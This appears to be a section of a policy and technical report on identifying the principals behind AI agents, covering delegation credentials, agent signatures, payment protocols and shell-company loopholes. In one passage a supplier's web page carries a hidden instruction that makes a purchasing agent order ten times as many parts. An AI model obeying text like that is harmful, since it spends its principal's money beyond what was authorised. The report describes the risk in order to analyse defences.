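In a sale on credit, a bank guarantee or a reliable payment record can largely replace the counterparty's name. The name is harder to replace when one side has to keep performing for years. Suppose the manufacturer's agent finds a supplier that promises spare parts for its milking machines until 2036, but the supplier's agent won't say which company it represents. If the supplier closed, a guarantor could pay damages but could not make the parts. The manufacturer would want to know how long the company had existed, who ran its factory and whether it had abandoned other customers. Without a name, it would have to trust somebody else's answers.

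Sanctions give sellers a legal reason to care who the buyer is. A seller in the United States can face a civil penalty for supplying someone on a sanctions list even if it did not know who the buyer was. Being paid in advance does not protect the seller, since taking the money may itself break the law. A registry that knew the principal could check the list and tell the workshop only whether it had found a match. Before relying on this, the workshop would want to know how recently the registry had checked, whether it had looked at the buyer's owners, and who would pay the penalty if the registry was wrong.

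A registry would have more trouble with conflicts of interest, because it would have no record of the seller's existing clients. If an AI agent asks a law firm for advice on suing a pump maker, the firm has to check that the pump maker is not a client. It also needs the name of the agent's principal, because the principal might be the opponent in another of the firm's cases. The firm should get both names before the agent sends any confidential details, because once it has read those details it may have to give up both the new client and the existing one.

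## How technical identity schemes link an agent to its principal, and where the link fails

A workshop that asks an AI agent for its principal's name before giving credit also needs to know the answer is true, because anyone can type a manufacturer's name at the bottom of an email. Most schemes for identifying AI agents therefore use digital signatures, which make it much harder to send an order in someone else's name.

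To sign documents, a firm creates two linked keys, a private one it keeps secret and a public one it hands out. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. Software condenses the order for 200 impellers into a single number, say 4. The firm raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, which is the signature. The workshop raises 16 to the third power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the order. If someone had changed 200 to 2,000 on the way, the order would condense to a different number and the check would fail. Real keys are far longer, so that nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

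A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact message. It doesn't reveal who that was, so somebody the workshop trusts has to connect the key to a name.

### Following one order along the chain

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how to link an agent to its principal using login systems that most websites already support. Suppose the dairy-equipment manufacturer uses this design to order impellers.

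The chain starts with an issuer that checks who the manufacturer is. In this design the issuer is an OpenID provider, a company that lets people use their account with it to log in to other websites, as Google does. What the workshop learns depends on what the issuer checked. If it only confirmed an email address, the workshop learns that somebody controls that address, about as much as CSX knew when it let a stranger take its railcars. If it looked at the company register and a director's passport, the workshop learns that the company exists and that a real director is using it. Neither check shows whether the company can pay.

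The manufacturer then signs a delegation credential, a statement that gives the agent certain powers. The credential identifies the agent and its key, and might let it buy pump parts for up to $80,000 until 31 December. The signature proves that someone with the manufacturer's key granted these powers, but not that this person was entitled to do so, since an intern using the finance director's laptop could produce the same signature.

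The workshop's software would read the limit and reject any order above it, as it would with an A-corp's certificate. South and colleagues expect sellers to rely less on apparent authority as a result.

This works only for limits that a computer can check, such as "no more than $80,000", and not for ones like "only what we need for the spring". South and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate plain instructions into formal rules, which the user would then approve. They concede that users may miss mistakes in the translation, and that people who get too many approval requests stop reading them.

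Next, the agent signs the order with its own key. This proves that someone or something with that key sent it, but not that the manufacturer wanted it. If a supplier had hidden an instruction on its web page to order ten times as many impellers, and the agent obeyed, the signature would still be valid. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) add in *AI Identity* that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that identifies an agent cannot guarantee what the agent will do.

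The workshop checks the chain backwards. It compares the order with the agent's key, the delegation credential with the manufacturer's key, and the manufacturer's identity with the issuer's records. It also checks the amount and the date, and whether the manufacturer has withdrawn the credential. That last check depends on how recent the workshop's information is. If the workshop downloads the list of withdrawn credentials every night, it may accept an order at four in the afternoon from an agent the manufacturer dismissed at nine that morning.

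The workshop also can't see what the agent has ordered elsewhere. As with a bond, somebody has to keep a running total, or the agent could spend its $80,000 several times over.

Finally, *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes that each record in a log of an agent's actions contain a hash of the previous record, a short fingerprint computed from that record's contents. If someone altered the record of last month's order, its fingerprint would change and no longer match the hash stored in the next record. But an operator could delete the newest records and leave an intact chain behind, so the workshop should keep its own copy of the record for its order.

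### Which part of the chain each scheme supplies

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, roughly a single chat session. The ID could link to documentation about the system, past incidents and the IDs of any agents that created it. A counterparty could then report a malfunctioning agent to the company running it. The ID would include the user's identity only where the stakes are high, and perhaps only government authorities should see it. These IDs therefore mainly identify the software and its provider.

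Later proposals also identified the principal. Chan later wrote about binding identities to agents and helped design the delegation credential described above. That design weakens privacy because the OpenID provider can see which services an agent visits and build a profile of its owner. South and colleagues suggest pairwise pseudonyms as a partial remedy. They also describe verifiable credentials, which the holder keeps and shows directly to a seller, revealing only the facts the seller needs. But the tools for renewing and withdrawing these credentials are less mature.

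Web Bot Auth covers much less of the chain. It is a draft standard for the kind of signature that ChatGPT Agent already attaches to its web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is the current version, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. An agent signs each request and gives a web address that hosts its public keys. A website that fetches the keys can confirm that whoever controls that address vouches for the signature.

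This lets a website recognise an agent it has dealt with before, or block one that misbehaved. But the draft warns that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", and it does not cover delegation. It advises against tying a key to a particular human, since websites could use the key to track that person. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. A related draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an agent publish a card with its identity and purpose, but whoever runs the agent writes the card.

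Payment companies have gone further, because they need to know that the cardholder agreed to the purchase. Google's payment protocol, AP2, uses signed statements called mandates. Under *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present sees the final basket and signs for it. A user who will be absent instead signs an open mandate containing the agent's public key and limits on what the agent may buy. The agent then signs for a particular basket, and the merchant checks that the basket falls within the limits. The user must sign on a screen run by ordinary code rather than by a language model, which might misrepresent what the user is agreeing to.

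If the manufacturer paid by card and then told its bank that the agent had no authority to order the impellers, AP2's mandates and receipts would show what the manufacturer had signed and what the agent had bought. The workshop would not necessarily learn the manufacturer's name from them, because agents must show only the parts of a mandate that the other side needs. A merchant may also rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of checking the user's signature, in which case it has only the provider's word that the user agreed.

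Visa (2025) introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for many websites. An agent that Visa has approved signs its requests and tells the merchant that they are for viewing or buying a product. It can also include payment details and indicate whether the shopper already has an account with the merchant, so the merchant can recognise an existing customer behind the agent.

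Both protocols suit purchases paid for at checkout but are much less useful for orders on credit. However, AP2 can accommodate new kinds of payment, so a bank that guarantees invoices could include its guarantee in a mandate.

A company that wants to prove its identity can use a verifiable legal entity identifier (vLEI), a signed, digital version of the code that identifies each party to a swap. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees the codes, authorises issuers to check companies and give them credentials. A company can then give a credential to a person in a particular role, such as purchasing director, who could use it to sign the agent's delegation. That would rule out delegation by an unauthorised employee, unless the employee had obtained the director's credential. The underlying records can include a company's corporate parent, but not the people who ultimately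 own it.

Every EU member state must offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. A dairy farmer could use one to prove who he is before authorising an agent, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that legislators designed the wallet for citizens, not for agents. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate wallet for businesses, which is closer to what the manufacturer needs because it would let businesses identify themselves, sign documents and authorise others to act for them.

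The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, has published a concept paper on identity for AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues think the paper's direction is sound but note that it gives no guidance on implementation. NIST also started a broader initiative on agent standards in February 2026.

Hood's proposal comes closest to the view that the principal should always be named. Every request would carry an identifier for the agent's owner, linked to a document giving the owner's legal identity. Systems that follow the protocol would refuse an agent they could not look up and give only the lowest level of trust to an agent without an identifiable owner. But Hood submitted the proposal as an individual, and it has no formal standing at the IETF.

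| Scheme | Whom it names | To whom | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues: agent IDs | Agent and provider, with the user only in high-stakes settings | Anyone the agent deals with, but perhaps only authorities for the user | Research proposal |
| South and colleagues: delegation credentials | Agent and principal | Services the agent contacts | Research proposal |
| Web Bot Auth | Whoever controls a web address, often the provider | Websites | IETF working-group draft of September 2026 |
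| AP2 | Agent's key and proof of the user's consent, not always a name | Merchants and payment companies | Version 0.2 published |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Approved agent, and whether the merchant knows the shopper | Merchants | Available since October 2025, at first for Visa's network |
| vLEI | Company, and the person signing for it | Anyone the company shows it to | In use |
| EU digital identity wallet | Mainly individuals | Anyone the holder shows it to | Due in every member state by the end of 2026 |
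| EU business wallet | Company | Anyone the company shows it to | Proposed in November 2025 |
| NIST's agent-identity work | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Concept paper |
| Hood: AGTP identifiers | Agent and owner | Every recipient | Individual draft with an expiry date of 3 December 2026 |

The payment schemes may converge. In April the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets standards for passwordless login, began work on common rules for agents, starting from AP2 and a similar design by Mastercard.

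A common format would still not settle who is legally responsible for an agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose registering each agent to an identified legal person. Their criticism seems right for a system like Web Bot Auth, but too harsh for a delegation credential signed by a verified company. Such a credential is good evidence of who authorised the agent's order, and a court could treat it like a signed letter.

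### Stolen keys, copied agents and sub-agents

A thief who copies the agent's private key can sign orders that look exactly like the manufacturer's. Under the American model law on electronic transactions, the signature would be evidence that the order came from the manufacturer. But if the manufacturer could show that a thief had sent it, the workshop would probably have no claim for the price, even though it had checked everything correctly.

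How long a thief can use a stolen key depends on how quickly sellers learn of the theft. Web Bot Auth has no way to alert them. The operator can only remove the key from its published list, and each website keeps accepting the key until it next fetches the list. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent has had time to finish its task, after which the mandate is of little use to a thief who has the key.

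Many firms don't yet give each agent its own key. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6 per cent of organisations run their agents on shared keys, and only 21.9 per cent treat agents as having separate identities. If ten purchasing agents share one key, the workshop can still trace an order to the manufacturer, but the manufacturer may be unable to tell which agent placed it. To stop one faulty agent, the manufacturer would have to cut off all ten.

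Copying an agent causes similar confusion. An operator can start a hundred copies of the same program, and if they all have the same key, their signatures are indistinguishable. Otsuka and colleagues write that only tying the key to specific hardware can prevent this. Copying matters less to the workshop than theft does, because the manufacturer authorised the key and should have to pay whichever copy placed the order. It is a bigger problem for spending limits, since each copy might spend the whole $80,000.

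Somebody might also keep the key and change the software behind it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, want an agent to prove it is running the code its owner registered. They use a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a program ran correctly without revealing its secrets. The owner would also have to pass a biometric check, such as a face scan, to operate the agent. In their prototype, a counterparty can check such a proof within milliseconds.

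These checks would stop a thief who had only the key. They would be less useful for an agent that uses a language model run by another company, because that company can change the model while the registered code stays the same. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) therefore also proposes comparing an agent's behaviour with its past record. It also proposes having owners sign time-limited delegations, to prevent them from later denying responsibility. An owner could still claim that someone had stolen the key, and a court would have to decide whether to believe him.

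Agents that delegate to other agents lengthen the chain. Suppose the manufacturer's agent asks a second agent to collect quotes, and the second asks a third to place the order. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would forbid an agent from delegating more authority than it has, and would require the recipient to check every link back to the start. These rules limit each sub-agent's authority but not their combined authority. An agent with a limit of $100,000 could authorise five sub-agents to spend $60,000 each. Every link would pass the check, but the sub-agents could spend $300,000 in total.

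Agents don't yet have a common way to prove a chain of delegation that passes through several agents. AP2 leaves delegation between agents for later, and Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking such chains.

Chan and colleagues describe how linked IDs might help the police trace a fraudster who tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent starts several sub-agents at different AI companies, and the telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, investigators follow the links back to the original agent and then to its user. They admit that the police could probably do this anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs would mainly save time. The fraudster could also avoid the IDs by running his own agents.

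### Refusing agents without identification

Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider that could attach an ID to the agent. With a good enough open model, the person behind the matplotlib attack would not have needed any AI company's service. People who run their own models can ignore voluntary ID schemes unless the services their agents use require identification.

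Chan and colleagues would introduce IDs first for services where an agent can do the most damage, such as those that move large sums or contact people. A bank could demand an ID for a big transfer, and governments could require banks to do so. A lower-risk website might accept agents without IDs but limit how many requests they can make. Chan and colleagues compare this approach to the spread of encrypted websites, which became normal after browsers began warning people about unencrypted ones.

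To refuse unidentified agents, a website first has to recognise them as agents. Meunier and Major stress that a website can't infer who sent a request from a missing signature, because most traffic is unsigned. An agent that imitates a human well enough will get past the rule unless the website makes its human visitors identify themselves too, which would be a heavy burden to impose just to keep bots off a discussion forum.

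The workshop can avoid this difficulty by basing its rule on the terms of the deal. If it gives credit only to buyers whose names it has verified, it does not need to know whether a clerk or a program wrote the email. It could still accept advance payment from anyone, as a shop accepts cash, except where sanctions or other laws require a name.

If many businesses insist on identification, whoever decides which IDs count will also decide which agents can trade. Visa already has this power within its own scheme, where an agent must pass Visa's vetting before it receives a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Cloudflare helped develop Visa's protocol and employs one of the two people writing the Web Bot Auth draft. It also screens visitors for many websites, so its choices about unsigned traffic could affect many agents.

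The danger is greatest for small operators. For example, a farmers' co-operative might build a purchasing agent on an open-weight model but be unable to afford a long approval process. Chan and colleagues warn that people in this position could lose access to services or have to use a large provider's agent. That would benefit the large providers, some of which also run shops or advertising businesses that compete with the agents they would be judging.

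One remedy that Chan and colleagues suggest is a service like Let's Encrypt, which automatically gives websites free security certificates. No one there decides which websites deserve a certificate, but the service normally checks only that the applicant controls the website's address, so a fraudster can pass as easily as an honest applicant. An issuer that investigates applicants gives sellers better evidence, but can more easily be slow, expensive or unfair. If sellers accepted any issuer that met a published standard, and issuers allowed appeals, a rejected applicant could at least challenge the decision or apply elsewhere.

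### What happened when telephone companies signed calls

Since June 2021, the Federal Communications Commission has required larger American telephone companies to add digital signatures to calls under a system known as STIR/SHAKEN. The company that signs a call also gives it a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and that the customer may use the number shown. A B means it knows the customer but cannot vouch for the number, and a C means it only received the call from elsewhere. The person who answers does not learn the customer's name from any of these grades.

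Many signatures never arrive, because older parts of the telephone network can't carry them. TransNexus, a telecoms software company, found in 2024 that only about two fifths of calls still had a signature when they reached the last company in the chain. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimates that Americans received about 58 billion automated calls in 2019 and 53 billion in 2024. Those totals include legitimate calls, such as dentists' reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, but the government was also suing the companies that carried such calls, so the signatures may explain only part of the drop.

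American law also requires a recorded or artificial voice to state at the start of a call who is responsible for it, and a business must give its registered name. This is probably the nearest American precedent for making AI agents name their principals. Honest callers comply, which helps people decide whether to stay on the line, but swindlers leave the name out or make one up.

Both safeguards failed in New Hampshire on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. Thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The recording did not mention Kramer, and the caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the network, gave them an A attestation, relying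 on its customer's assurance that the number was being used properly.

The records did later help investigators trace the calls from one telephone company to the next, and on 6 February the state's attorney general named a Texas firm, Life Corporation, as their source. But the firm had sent them for a client. Kramer admitted his part on 25 February, 35 days after the calls, once the magician had told NBC News his story. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more strictly. A jury acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges in 2025.

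Lingo's genuine signature supported a false statement. An issuer of agent credentials could make the same mistake if it accepted a consultancy's claim about its client's identity without checking. Making issuers pay for careless checks, as Lingo had to, gives them a reason to verify clients' identities themselves. It would also make credentials more expensive and issuers more inclined to turn away customers like the farmers' co-operative.

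### Straw principals and the companies people hide behind

A careful issuer can still identify the wrong principal. Suppose the workshop won't give the manufacturer credit, so the manufacturer sets up a company called Harbour Purchasing, with a cousin as its nominal head. The issuer checks the cousin's passport and the company's registration, and both are real. Harbour Purchasing signs a delegation credential, the agent signs the order, and every signature is valid. The workshop doesn't recognise the company's name and ships the impellers to this straw principal without learning that the manufacturer is behind the order.

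Anonymous shell companies have been easy to obtain. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that set up companies for a fee, across 182 countries. International standards require these firms to find out who their customers are. Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all.

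If five such firms replied to the manufacturer, and each independently had a 48 per cent chance of not asking for proper identification, the chance that at least one would fail to ask is about 96 per cent. The emails measured only what firms asked for in correspondence, and some might have asked for more before completing the paperwork. But a customer can keep trying firms until one completes the paperwork without asking for more.

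In the experiment, emails that mentioned the international rules did not make firms more likely to follow them, and emails that offered extra money to avoid the rules made firms less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms in tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. An identity scheme for agents that accepts credentials from many countries would have the same weakness, because a principal who wants to hide can choose the least careful issuer.

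Governments have tried to expose the people who ultimately own or control companies by creating registers of these "beneficial owners". The United States began collecting their names in January 2024 and expected about 32 million companies to report. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so only some foreign companies still had to report. The register was never public, so the workshop could not have searched it for the owner of Harbour Purchasing, but an issuer or a bank with permission could have.

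The European Union went further in 2018, when it required member states to open their registers to everyone. In November 2022 the Court of Justice struck down that requirement as a serious and unjustified interference with privacy, and several countries closed their registers within days. Under rules that member states had to adopt by July 2026, people with a legitimate interest can get access again. They include journalists who investigate money laundering and people who want to check that a company they are about to do business with has no link to money laundering. A workshop that only wants to know whether its new customer is an old debtor does not clearly qualify.
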